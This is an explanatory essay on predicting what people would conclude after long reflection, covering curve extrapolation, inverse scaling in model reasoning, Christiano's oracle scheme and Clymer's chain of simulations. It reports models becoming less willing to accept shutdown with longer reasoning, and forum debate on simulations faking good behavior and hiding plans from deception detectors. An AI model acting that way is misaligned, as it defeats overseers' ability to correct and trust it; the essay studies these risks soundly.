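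Once the 17-hour results are available, other curves will fit all five points but give different predictions for a month-long budget. The researchers can then check which formulas would have predicted the 17-hour results from those at shorter budgets, but a formula that passes may still fail at the next longer budget.

A theory of why judgments change can rule out some curve shapes in advance. Suppose people withhold approval because of doubts they can resolve by checking, and they have the same chance of resolving any given doubt each minute. The share of unresolved doubts then falls exponentially, and approval levels off quickly. If some doubts are much harder to resolve than others, people resolve the easy ones first, so the remaining share falls more and more slowly. Under certain assumptions about the mix of doubts, it approaches a power law like the ones in curves A and B. Such a theory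 would justify choosing one formula over another, and researchers could test it by recording when people resolve each doubt.

Knowing the cause of a trend may also help us predict when it will end. A coherent reasoner's beliefs have no trend, so something specific must make people's judgments move in a predictable direction. If people start out underconfident, the trend should stop when their confidence matches their evidence. If they are reading published arguments that are new to them, it should stop when they have read them all. If the people with 64 minutes had read everything relevant by minute 40, the rise up to that point would be a poor guide to the next four hours, even if it followed curve B exactly.

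Researchers can also fit a separate curve to each type of question. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers are sound, 20% contain a hidden flaw, and approval changes as follows.

| | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 45% | 58% | 69% | 76.5% |
| Flawed answers | 70% | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| All answers | 50% | 61% | 69% | 73% |

The bottom row is the same as before. Approval of the flawed answers has been falling since the fourth minute, but the average doesn't show it because there are more sound answers and approval of them is rising. If approval eventually reaches 90% for sound answers and 10% for flawed ones, the average will settle at 74%. Someone who extended the average and predicted 74% would be right about the average but far off for both types of answer.

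Splitting the data makes each curve less precise. Only 80 of the 400 judgments at each budget concern flawed answers, so the fall from 73% to 59% has a standard error of 7.4 points and could be chance. An equal split between the two types of answer would have reduced the standard error to 4.7 points and made a fall of this size clear. Researchers also need a way to recognize flawed answers without waiting for the slow judgments. A language model that can find errors in advance might do this well.

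### What an average says about one judgment

An average trend is even less useful for predicting what one person will conclude about one question. Approval could rise from 50% to 73% because 23% of people switch to approving and nobody switches away, or because 40% switch to approving and 17% switch away. Suppose Alice approves after one minute. In the first case, she will still approve after 64 minutes. In the second, there is a 34% chance that she won't, since 17 of every 50 people who approved at first change their minds.

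The four groups in the example contain different people, so their answers can't show which of these cases is true. Even a perfectly known average curve wouldn't show which of her answers Alice will change.

### How people's judgments change with time

Curves measured on real people cover a short range of budgets and have few points. In the pilot by Evans and colleagues, the best workers reached a plateau on political claims, but even that may only mark the point where they stopped trying.

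Experiments that force people to wait avoid part of this problem. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) describes one that Flanagan and other colleagues published in 2023. Participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, in cases where the rule's wording and purpose could conflict. For example, if a rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the wording, and a barefoot visitor with very dirty feet violates only the purpose. Some participants had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

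People were more literal with extra time. When an action violated a rule's wording, the share of people who considered the rule broken rose by about 48 percentage points in the fast group and 66 in the delayed group. The effect of violating the rule's purpose fell from 39 points to 24. The delay may not be the only cause, because the delayed group also had to justify each answer in a short paragraph and judged four cases instead of eight.

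Almost any curve can be drawn through only two budgets. If the effect of the wording kept growing by the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by 3.75, it would exceed 100 points after about three minutes, which is impossible. The growth must slow or stop, and Nunes and colleagues give a reason to think that it stops early. Earlier research suggested that the delay only gives people a chance to suppress an immediate moral reaction. Once they have suppressed it, more time should change nothing. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment had no group with a minute or an hour. It is consistent with Isler and Yilmaz's finding that forced delays made no difference on trick questions.

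A flat stretch in such an experiment may end when people can do something other than wait. Someone who has spent 15 seconds on a rule and would gain nothing from another minute might still change their mind after an afternoon reading how courts have applied similar rules. Changes in values may take even longer. In *ForeWord* (2026), the newsletter of Forethought, which researches rapid AI progress, Stefan Torges argues that people change what they value only through engagement, experience and practice over the course of a human life. If he is right, a judgment about values could stay the same from one hour to one month and then shift over the following decade, and a dataset that ends at one month would not show any sign of this shift.

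More thought can also make judgments worse. In the pilot, extra time improved the group's accuracy on political claims but raised individual squared errors, so the direction of the curve depended on the measure. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites some studies in which people who learned each other's opinions followed the crowd and became less accurate, and others in which discussion improved their estimates. If budgets up to an hour allow only solitary thought and longer ones include discussion, the curve may change direction at that point.

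### When longer reasoning makes models worse

Language models offer much more data. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can vary its length and repeat a question many times. Researchers measure the length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one setup, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

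In the simplest task, a model had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, after reading a description that also contained irrelevant numbers. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the setup where it chose how long to reason. This drop is weaker evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because the model may have reasoned longer when it was already confused. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups.

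In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were less predictive. When Gema and colleagues added examples of students with their actual grades, this shift mostly disappeared. People might make a similar mistake when they reflect, talking themselves out of a sound first impression by giving weight to every factor they can think of. Adding examples would be harder for questions of value, which have no known answers to use.

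The results for logic puzzles resemble curve C, but change direction once more. When the researchers set the reasoning length, Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered as the reasoning grew longer. A researcher who stopped at the first peak or at the low point would not have predicted the next reversal, even if their curve fit the data well.

Longer reasoning also changed what models said about themselves. Gema and colleagues asked them questions such as how they felt about a plan to unplug them. These questions have no answer key, which makes them closer to the judgments that developers want to predict. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3. A trend for one model would therefore have been misleading about the other.

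These reversals are not typical. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would produce them, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned longer. The models also date from 2025.

### Reasoning past the lengths used in training

Extrapolation has a close parallel in AI models. Developers train a model to reason up to some maximum length and can then let it reason for longer. If its performance keeps improving, its abilities extend beyond the lengths it was trained on.

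According to a Forethought analysis by James Tillman, the earliest reasoning models probably gained little from working past their training lengths. Tillman thinks the leading companies' models began to improve well past those lengths around the end of 2025, but the evidence is indirect because the companies don't publish their training lengths. He describes the improvement with two numbers: the multiple of the training length at which gains stop, and how fast performance rises beyond the training length compared with the earlier trend. Researchers who study people could report the same two numbers for budgets beyond those used to fit a curve.

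Experiments with small open models suggest that how far performance keeps improving past the training length depends on the method. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Cache* that with earlier training methods, performance usually leveled off beyond about three or four times the training length. Their method has the model reason for a while, summarize its progress, discard the full text and continue from the summary. A model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained on at most 16,000 tokens, solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems with that length and nearly 70% with about 500,000 tokens, roughly 30 times as many.

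Without summaries, long reasoning can break down. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gave a small model 64 separate multiplication problems to solve in order. The later problems were no harder than the earlier ones, but the model's accuracy fell steadily to below 5%, and it solved 47% overall. It solved 82% when its earlier text was regularly replaced with a short summary from a second model trained for this purpose. Even keeping only the last 256 tokens of its reasoning raised the figure to 74%. The accumulated text therefore caused the decline, not the amount of thinking.

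Cao and Xie also tested the method of Wu and colleagues on different types of problem. In this method, the model makes several full attempts and passes a summary from each to the next. On mathematics, accuracy was 43% if the model stopped at its first complete answer and 52% if it used all eight attempts. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, using all the attempts lowered accuracy from 50% at the first complete answer to about 41%. In some attempts the model wrongly concluded that a puzzle had no solution, and in later ones it repeated the mistake or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. So with the same model and method, more reasoning helped on one type of problem and hurt on the other, which an average over both would have hidden.

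Models with tools can also appear to reach their limit too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable an AI agent seems. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models on seven benchmarks and that success rates rose by up to 25%, with the largest gains in cybersecurity and software development. Similarly, a top budget that researchers choose for reasons of cost can be mistaken for the point where people's opinions settle.

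### How far the results for models apply to people

Nunes and colleagues gave people and models the same type of rule cases, which allows a fairly direct comparison. People became more literal when they had longer to think. The researchers tested five reasoning models at low, medium and high effort, with about 60 runs at each level. Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal with more effort. A violation of the wording raised its rate of "broken" verdicts by 79 points at low effort and by 69 at high effort. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. GPT-OSS, an open model, was more likely to give a "broken" verdict at low effort. Any of these models would have misled researchers who used it to predict which way people's judgments would move.

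Telling a model how much time a person has works no better. In another of the experiments, researchers simply told models about the 4-second limit or the 15-second wait, and the models gave one-token answers without extra reasoning. Two of the four newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, shifted in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 shifted the opposite way, giving the rule's purpose more weight in the delayed condition. The human results had been public since 2023, so the two models that matched people may have learned those results in training. A predictor should therefore be tested on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended.

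The amounts of thinking are also hard to compare. The Decoder reports that tasks which take human experts longer also take AI models more tokens. But Forethought cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that Claude Opus 4.5 needed 370 times as many tokens to gain as much as a person gains from ten times as long. For Opus 4.6, the next version, the figure was 46. Both estimates have large margins of error, but if they are even roughly right, the multiple of tokens needed to match a tenfold increase in human time fell by a factor of eight in a single update.

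METR expects the gains from extra spending to flatten out sooner for AI agents than for people on most current tasks, so a model that stops changing its answer is weak evidence that a person would have stopped too. The reasons for stopping may also differ. The model with the multiplication problems failed because its own earlier text interfered. People get tired and forget, but they can take notes, sleep and come back the next morning.

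Tillman expects long reasoning to work best where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics and computer security. On this view, the largest gains past the training length are weak evidence of similar gains on disputed political or moral questions, where neither people nor models can easily tell whether they are getting closer to an answer. Most of the tests also measure whether an answer is correct rather than whether it matches what a particular person would conclude.

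Simulated discussion can also mislead when one model plays every participant. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three small models from different companies estimate the number of disks in a jar, discuss their estimates and then answer again on their own. The discussion reduced the squared error of the individual answers by about 31%, much as it does for people. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing. A developer who wants to predict what Alice would conclude after a week of talking to colleagues might simulate the whole group with a single model. Her simulated opinion could then level off after the first exchange only because the simulated colleagues have nothing new to tell her.

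## Moving up in small steps

Researchers can move up in small steps instead of extrapolating a curve fitted to an hour of data directly to a month or a century. They use the best judgments available now to help people, or simulations of people, reach slightly better ones, and then use those for the next step. Each step is short, but any error it introduces can carry over into all the later ones.

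### A person with an oracle

Christiano described a version of this in his Arbital article. Suppose Alice has a few days to answer a question Q. She can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also ask an oracle, J, any other question and get an immediate answer. Christiano calls the answers she gives with J's help R[J]. R[J] should be at least as good as J in some sense, because she can always copy J's answer if she has nothing better.

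We can build such an oracle in levels. J₀ provides no information, so R[J₀] is whatever Alice concludes alone in, say, three days. Those answers become the next oracle, J₁, and her answers after three days with its help become J₂. If she asks ten questions in every session, an answer from J₂ rests on 33 days of work, three of her own and 30 behind the oracle's replies. An answer from J₃ rests on 333 days, and one from J₆ on 333,333 days, or about 913 years, though no single session lasts longer than three days.

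The higher levels are still extrapolation, even though none of them takes more time than a top budget of three days. A budget also includes tools and help, the help gets better at every level, and nobody has observed what Alice would conclude with an oracle as good as J₅.

Christiano defines considered judgment as the point where another level would change nothing:

J = R[J].

Suppose J gives Romney's claim a 30% chance of being true. Alice spends three days asking J about the budget figures, the reliability of her sources and the mistakes she might be making, and also ends at 30%. If the same is true of every other question, J represents her considered judgment.

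A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one such J exists, as long as its answers can be partly random. Suppose Alice always contradicts the oracle on some yes-or-no question. If J always says yes, she says no, and the answer keeps flipping at each level. But if J says yes half the time, she also says yes half the time, so their answers have the same probabilities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that climbing the levels leads to a fixed point, or that there is only one.

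Chess shows why the answers at a fixed point might be good. To find out whether White can win from some position, Alice lists White's moves and asks J about the position after each one. If J is right about those positions, she will be right about the original one. She can recognize checkmate without help, so correct answers spread backward from the end of the game to the beginning. She can do a long calculation in a similar way, by carrying out one step and asking J for the result of the rest. Most questions don't divide this neatly, but Alice can still ask J which method to use, what she has overlooked and where her reasoning is likely to fail.

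### Letting a predictor stand in for the oracle

Nobody has such an oracle, but a good enough predictor could replace it. In Christiano's design, a program keeps a log of questions and the answers Alice gave after working on them. J(Q) is the predictor's estimate of what would come next if someone added Q to the log.

When a user asks something, the program returns the prediction 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it also calls on Alice. She spends a few days on a training question, using the predictor as her oracle, and the program logs her answer. If the predictions are perfect, J's answer to a question always matches the one Alice gives after consulting J. The program then meets the definition of considered judgment without building the tree of sessions.

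This makes the human work manageable. At three days per session, 10,000 user questions would require about 100 sessions, or 300 days of Alice's time. The questions she asks during a session add almost nothing to this total, because each takes only a single prediction. Christiano mentions that similar tricks could reduce her workload further.

The design assumes a predictor that can already forecast the next log entry as well as a person could. The log also has to stay up to date, because the predictions will get worse if Alice's answers depend on recent events it doesn't mention.

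### Which questions to train on

Christiano's first version picked the training questions at random from all possible questions, which he represented as computer files of up to a gigabyte. Almost all such files are gibberish. If 99.999% are, a predictor that is right about all the gibberish could be wrong about every meaningful question and still be 99.999% accurate.

If Alice flips 100,000 coins and they spell out a sensible question about scientific method, she will probably suspect that something strange is going on. A predictor trained on random questions has to estimate the answer she would give in that situation, which may differ from the one she would give a colleague.

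The repair is to train on the kinds of questions that the oracle actually receives. The predictor learns to do two jobs, and a marker in the log shows which one comes next. After a 0, it sees a question and has to predict Alice's answer. After a 1, it has to predict what the next question will be. A training round then works as follows:

1. The program answers the user's question with a prediction.
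2. It adds a 1 to a copy of the log and has the predictor generate a likely next question. This becomes the training question.
3. Alice works on the training question for a few days, asking the oracle whatever she likes.
4. The program picks one of the questions that the oracle received during this round, from the user or from Alice.
5. Half the time, the program logs a 0, the training question and Alice's answer. The other half, it logs a 1 and the question it picked in step 4.

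Step 4 includes Alice's own questions, so these become training questions too. If, while judging a video lecture, she asks whether the lecturer's sources are reliable, she will later get similar questions to work through in full. Those sessions produce further questions, and so on down the tree.

The method is still weak on rare questions. A million user questions will lead to about 10,000 training rounds, so if one question in 10,000 concerns a new kind of medical treatment, only about one round will cover it. The predictor could get all such questions wrong with little effect on its average performance. The method trains mostly on the questions people ask most often, which may not be the ones where mistakes do the most damage.

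### The four-year-old and the virus

Christiano raises two main doubts about his own definition. The first is whether the person at the center is capable enough. A four-year-old with a perfect oracle would still play terrible chess, because the child wouldn't know what to ask or how to use the replies. The child's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than a first reaction. The same is true of an adult with only a few seconds per question.

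He thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days is past some threshold, because adults know to ask how they should approach a problem and have time to use the reply. If no such threshold exists, a much smarter person might look at our considered judgments the way we look at the child's, though those judgments might still be far wiser than our current conclusions. If a threshold does exist, the choice of time budget matters, because the threshold is probably well above 30 seconds. A tree built from fast judgments could then fail even if one built from three-day judgments worked.

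The second doubt concerns harmful fixed points. If some text V made anyone who read it answer their current question with V, then a J that answered everything with V would satisfy J = R[J], because Alice would read V and reply with V. By definition, V would then be her considered judgment on every subject.

Christiano considers this extreme case unlikely, since Alice can answer some questions without consulting the oracle, and it isn't clear that any text could have this effect. Milder versions are more plausible. If she searches through every possible plan for the best one, she may find a plan that is persuasive but wrong, and everyone who relies on her answer will then be wrong too. Loops are another danger. If her answer to question A depends on J's answer to B, and her answer to B depends on J's answer to A, then "yes" to both and "no" to both can each be stable. This can happen even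 in chess, because positions can repeat.

Alice can guard against mistakes by asking whether reading a particular answer would lead her into one, running the same check in different ways, and dividing the work into smaller pieces. But each check can introduce new errors, so these defenses work only if checking removes errors faster than it adds them. Christiano suspects that careful people can manage this. If they can't, he would restrict Alice to chains of questions that end in something she can answer directly, which rules out loops.

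### Building the predictor level by level

If no predictor is good enough at the start, developers can try to improve one gradually. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of another of Christiano's schemes, describes how. The scheme begins with a system that people trust, which could be a person. Amplification makes the system more capable but slower, for example by giving it more time or many copies of itself to consult. Distillation then trains a new model to give the amplified system's answers quickly. The new model is usually somewhat worse than the amplified system but better than the original, and it becomes the starting point for the next round.

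In Christiano's notation, amplification turns Jₙ into R[Jₙ], and distillation produces Jₙ₊₁, a fast approximation of R[Jₙ]. In the example with ten questions per session, one answer from J₆ would take 111,111 sessions without distillation. Once the previous level has been distilled, each answer at a new level takes one session and ten quick replies from the distilled model.

Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, and the network learns to suggest those immediately. The rules of Go determine who has won, which keeps the process on course. But a question of value has no final score to show that the last ten rounds went wrong, so both steps of the scheme have to preserve whatever made the original system trustworthy.

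In the first experiments, OpenAI used an algorithm in place of human judgment, because working with people introduces complications and tasks beyond human ability were too hard for a prototype. OpenAI wanted to show that amplification can work in a simple setting, so the results give little evidence about whether people can divide up difficult questions and combine the answers.

### From three months to a thousand years

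Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, took up the idea in the discussion of his 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. The essay argues that human safety researchers should aim to hand over their work to AI systems at least as competent and trustworthy as they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about controlling advanced AI, asked how this could work if people can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones. Suppose a foundation holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, and its judges always give the prize to an essay that reassures them. An AI trained on the judges' ratings would learn to reassure them.

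Clymer agreed that training an AI to tell people what they want to hear would fail. He suggested simulating a top expert, such as Yudkowsky, doing a small amount of work and building up from there. Developers would first train an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies of it would together produce the kind of work he might do in six months, which would help create a six-month simulation. Copies of the three-month version would also check the new one, and Clymer was willing to bet that ten of them could tell whether it was as competent as Yudkowsky would be after six months. The six-month version would then help create a 12-month version, and so on up to many decades.

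This approach is appealing because no simulation has to judge a successor very different from itself. It also shifts the target from people's conclusions to how they reach them. Clymer would check whether a simulation updates its views on new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and if it isn't hiding other aims, he expects its conclusions after long reasoning to be about as good as the ones those people would reach with the same amount of work.

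Another comment compared the plan to a government in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer replied that his plan depends on trust, not control. The three-month simulation can supervise the six-month simulation on short tasks, but has to trust it to build the 12-month version. The simulations at the end of the chain could do something else, and the people at the beginning would have no way to stop them.

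### Work that cannot be split up

One commenter called the use of copies unworkable in general. In some calculations, each step needs the result of the one before it, so adding workers hardly speeds them up. The same is true of research in which each experiment depends on the last. Ten simulations working for three months each do 30 months of labor in total, but they may not be able to do what one person does in six months.

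The copies could also work one after another. Each would then know only what the previous one wrote down, and much of what a person learns in three months never gets into their notes. Dividing the work into trivially small steps would solve that problem, but a system made entirely of safe parts isn't necessarily safe.

The commenter added that Ought had tried roughly this experiment and that it had failed. People took turns working on difficult programming puzzles for a few minutes each and left notes for the next person. One participant recalled that people spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

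This is evidence against splitting work into very small pieces, but turns of a few minutes barely leave time to read the notes. If Christiano is right about a threshold, three-month turns could succeed where these failed. Language models that continue from their own summaries have improved on mathematics but lost accuracy on a number puzzle.

Clymer largely conceded the point about efficiency. He called his proposal "very suboptimal" and said he had only meant to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers. He expects developers to instead train AI systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then do some training on tasks that are hard to check. Those systems would build their successors in much the same way until they found better methods. The commenter then asked why success on checkable tasks should carry over to hard-to-check ones, which was close to Yudkowsky's original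 question. Clymer again proposed testing how a system revises its views, but that test still depends on people recognizing which revisions are reasonable.

### Simulations that feign good behavior

Clymer considers deliberate deception the main problem for humans to solve. A simulation might do its six-month tasks well while planning to act differently once it has the job of creating its successor. He hopes that developers can detect such reasoning. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, asked what they would do after detecting it. If they train the simulation until the detector stops responding, they will probably teach it to hide its plans better.

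A third participant suggested using the detector only to reject simulations, never to train them. Suppose half of all training runs produce a simulation that fakes good behavior, and the detector catches 90% of these without false alarms. Out of 100 runs, 50 honest simulations and 5 deceptive ones pass, so 9% of the accepted simulations are deceptive. If developers instead train every simulation they catch until it passes, all 100 pass and as many as 50 may still be deceptive.

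Another commenter pointed out that rejecting simulations is also a way of selecting them. If developers keep changing their methods until something passes, they may end up with simulations that the detector is bad at catching. The third participant agreed in principle but noted that in ordinary machine learning, using a test to choose between models distorts the test much less than training on it does.

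Clymer proposed using one detector to check whether training against another had removed the deception or only hidden it. Habryka thought developers mostly wouldn't be able to tell, and that this was almost the whole difficulty of AI alignment. Clymer accepted that the work would be tricky and require some paranoia, but thought researchers could make progress through experiments. Neither had conclusive evidence.

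Yudkowsky doubted that the first step was possible. He compared the AI to an actress playing him and argued that any actress good enough to succeed would become dangerous herself. Accurate predictions don't prove good intentions, because an AI can predict what a person would say without sharing that person's aims. Clymer said he would not be surprised if this happened by default, and that most of the work left for humans is preventing it in the earliest simulations.

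A simulation can also go wrong without deceiving anyone. One commenter imagined a kind and well-behaved musician who was put in charge of a country's economy and ruined it. The musician's kindness was real, but the job required other skills. Reasoning about unfamiliar moral questions is also a skill, and an AI could lack it even if it behaved well throughout training. Comparing several simulations may not reveal the problem, because two that reason well can still disagree about morality.

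Clymer replied that his AI systems would follow instructions and wouldn't need to settle new moral questions when the stakes are high. This may be enough for safety research, but it doesn't help if we want to know what Alice would conclude about such a question after long reflection.

### How errors add up

Twelve doublings turn three months into 12,288 months, or 1,024 years. Suppose that each doubling has a 98% chance of producing a simulation that still reaches the conclusions the real person would reach. If failures are independent and nobody ever repairs one, the chance that the final simulation is faithful is

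0.98¹² ≈ 78%.

| Fidelity per doubling | After 4 doublings (4 years) | After 8 doublings (64 years) | After 12 doublings (1,024 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 78% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% |

To be 95% sure of the final simulation, developers would need a fidelity of about 99.6% at every step.

Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step, or if they give the simulations more chances to correct mistakes. If each step multiplied the time by 1.41 instead of 2, the same climb would take 24 steps. With half the risk per step, or 1%, the chance of success would still be 79%. With a quarter of the risk, it would rise to 89%.

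Clymer is counting on the simulations to notice when something has gone wrong and fix it. He compares a faithful simulation to a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back after a small push. Suppose a faithful simulation still has a 2% chance of failing at each doubling, but an unfaithful one now has a 50% chance of being repaired. The chance that the final simulation is faithful rises from 78% to 96%, and it would stay there however many doublings followed. Even a 10% chance of repair would raise it to 87%. Clymer says he doesn't know whether real simulations would behave like the ball in the bowl.

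Errors that the simulations share are the main threat to correction. Suppose ten copies check every new simulation, and each has a 50% chance of missing a given fault. If they miss faults independently, all ten will miss the same one only about 0.1% of the time. The risk per doubling then falls from 2% to 0.002%, and the whole climb is almost certain to succeed. If the copies all miss the same faults, ten are no better than one. Half of the faults get through, and the climb has an 89% chance of success. Clymer therefore suggests a varied population of simulations that are likely to fail in different ways. Copies of a deceptive simulation may not even try to report the fault.

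Shared errors also matter when nothing fails outright. Suppose each doubling moves the simulated Alice's answer to a question by 2 percentage points. If the direction is random each time, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical total after 12 doublings is about 7 points. If the shifts all go in the same direction, the total is 24 points. Correction could also limit the total, which would never exceed 4 points if every step removed half of the shift it inherited. But if each simulation is compared only with its successor, every comparison will show a 2-point change, and the 24-point total may go undetected.

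All these figures assume that the last doubling is as reliable as the first. Developers could compare the first few simulations with people who had actually worked for six months or a year, but they couldn't check a simulation of 64 years of work this way. If the risk per doubling were 2% for the first three doublings, 4% for the next three, 8% for the three after that and 16% for the last three, the chance of a faithful result after 1,024 years would be 38% instead of 78%. The first three doublings, which cover two years of work, would look the same in both cases.

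## Testing predictions against slower judgments

To test a predictor, researchers hide the slowest judgments they have, fit the predictor to the faster ones, and compare its predictions with the hidden judgments. This works only for amounts of time that people can actually spend on a judgment, so nobody can check a simulation of 64 years of work.

### The hold-out procedure

Suppose a team has judgments made in 30 seconds, 6 minutes and 72 minutes, so that each budget is 12 times the one before. The test then runs as follows:

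1. Hide all the 72-minute judgments.
2. Fit the predictor to the 30-second and 6-minute judgments.
3. Record its predictions for 72 minutes before anyone looks at the hidden answers.
4. Compare its errors with those of simple baselines, overall and for each type of question.
5. Check its calibration.
6. Add the 72-minute judgments to the training data, collect new judgments at 14.4 hours (12 times as long again) and repeat the test.

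The team has to hide all the 72-minute judgments. If it hides only some, it is testing interpolation, as Evans and colleagues did in 2018. Recording the predictions first matters because different curves can fit the judgments made in less time equally well, and a team that has seen the 72-minute judgments may pick whichever curve matches them.

The simplest baseline is no change, which predicts that Alice will give the same answers after 72 minutes as she did after 6. Another baseline, constant stretching, assumes that her confidence keeps growing at the same rate. If multiplying the log-odds of her 30-second answers by 1.6 best predicts her 6-minute answers, this baseline multiplies the log-odds of her 6-minute answers by 1.6 to predict her 72-minute ones. A more complicated model is useful for predicting the 72-minute answers only if it beats both baselines.

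Here are illustrative squared errors for 200 hidden judgments.

| Method | Fermi questions (100) | Political claims (60) | Value questions (40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Constant stretching | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Trained model | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.063 |

Overall, the model's error is 30% lower than the no-change baseline's. On value questions, however, it is twice the baseline's, which a team would miss if it looked only at the last column. With 40 questions, this difference could be due to chance. If the gap between the two methods' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the average gap of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.016. The team should collect more value questions before choosing a method for them.

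The team can check calibration by having the model give, for each answer, a range that should contain Alice's judgment 80% of the time. If the model is well calibrated, about 160 of the 200 hidden judgments should fall inside their ranges. If only 140 do, the model is overconfident, because chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall of 20.

### A factor of 12 and a factor of 88 million

Suppose a method predicts 6-minute judgments well from judgments made in 30 seconds or less. It has then worked across a 12-fold increase in time. Going from 6 minutes to 1,000 years multiplies the time by about 88 million, or 7.4 more 12-fold increases. The first seven lead to 72 minutes, 14.4 hours, 7.2 days, 12 weeks, 2.8 years, 34 years and 409 years.

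A simple formula gives a sense of how far one success should reassure us. If we start with no idea how reliable the method is, treating every success rate as equally likely, then after n passes in a row the chance that it also passes the next m tests is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

This is a version of Laplace's rule of succession. After one pass, the chance of passing seven more tests is 2/9, or 22%. After passes at 6 minutes, 72 minutes, 14.4 hours and 7.2 days, a little over four steps remain, and the chance of passing four more is 5/9, or 56%. But 200 judgments of 7.2 days (173 hours) each would take one person 17 years of full-time work.

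Even these percentages are probably too high, because under the formula, later steps are no riskier than earlier ones. Someone with 72 minutes mostly reads and thinks, but over 12 weeks people also talk to friends and change their minds for reasons unrelated to the question. Nobody lives long enough to deliberate for 409 years. A pass therefore supports using the method for similar people and questions at about the next time budget. A failure can be more informative, because if a method can't predict the effect of an extra hour, we have little reason to trust its predictions about a century.

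### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) proposes a way to run such tests continuously. In its example, a reviewer called Samantha rates research papers from 1 to 10. Other people predict her ratings of 100 papers, and she then reviews 10 of them, chosen at random. The predictors don't know which ones she will review, so they have a reason to try hard on all 100. Because she reviews only a tenth of the papers, she can spend 40 hours on each instead of 4.

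*Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting*, by Lagerros and colleagues, tried something similar with a real researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who is known for checking the factual claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, plus one about the book's overall reliability, and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim. She spent six hours investigating eight claims chosen at random.

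The team averaged the forecasts and scored them by the logarithm of the probability they had given to Van Nostrand's conclusions, so a perfect score is zero. A group of 19 people, many of them experienced forecasters, scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving that event 5%. A second group, recruited from an online work platform, did about as badly as her quick estimates.

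Her three-minute estimates serve as the no-change baseline, and the experienced group clearly beat it. But she gave each estimate as a range of possible values, and a logarithmic score heavily penalizes ranges that are too narrow. Some of the gap may therefore come from her early overconfidence. Widening her ranges to correct for this would make the baseline fairer.

The forecasters also had some influence on the answers they were predicting. To save time, Van Nostrand received the sources they had found, with their opinions removed. Their choice of sources could have steered her toward a conclusion, even if they didn't mean it to. A stricter test would have had her investigate some of the claims without these sources.

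Getting predictions from all 19 people cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, but most of the improvement came from the first two predictions, so a smaller group might have been good value. Lagerros and colleagues describe the project as an exploration meant to show that such forecasts are possible. It covered one researcher and one book, and the forecasters did their own research instead of extrapolating from her fast judgments. A language model could now do that research much more cheaply.

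### Predicting opinions after deliberation

Deliberative polls offer slow judgments on contested political questions. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information, let them discuss the issue, and survey them again. Average opinions often change substantially between the two surveys.

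Two studies from September 2026 tested whether language models can predict these changes. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed immigration, health care and other issues. They told models to answer as each voter, based on 13 characteristics such as party, age and income. The models answered all or some of 72 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with and without a balanced briefing.

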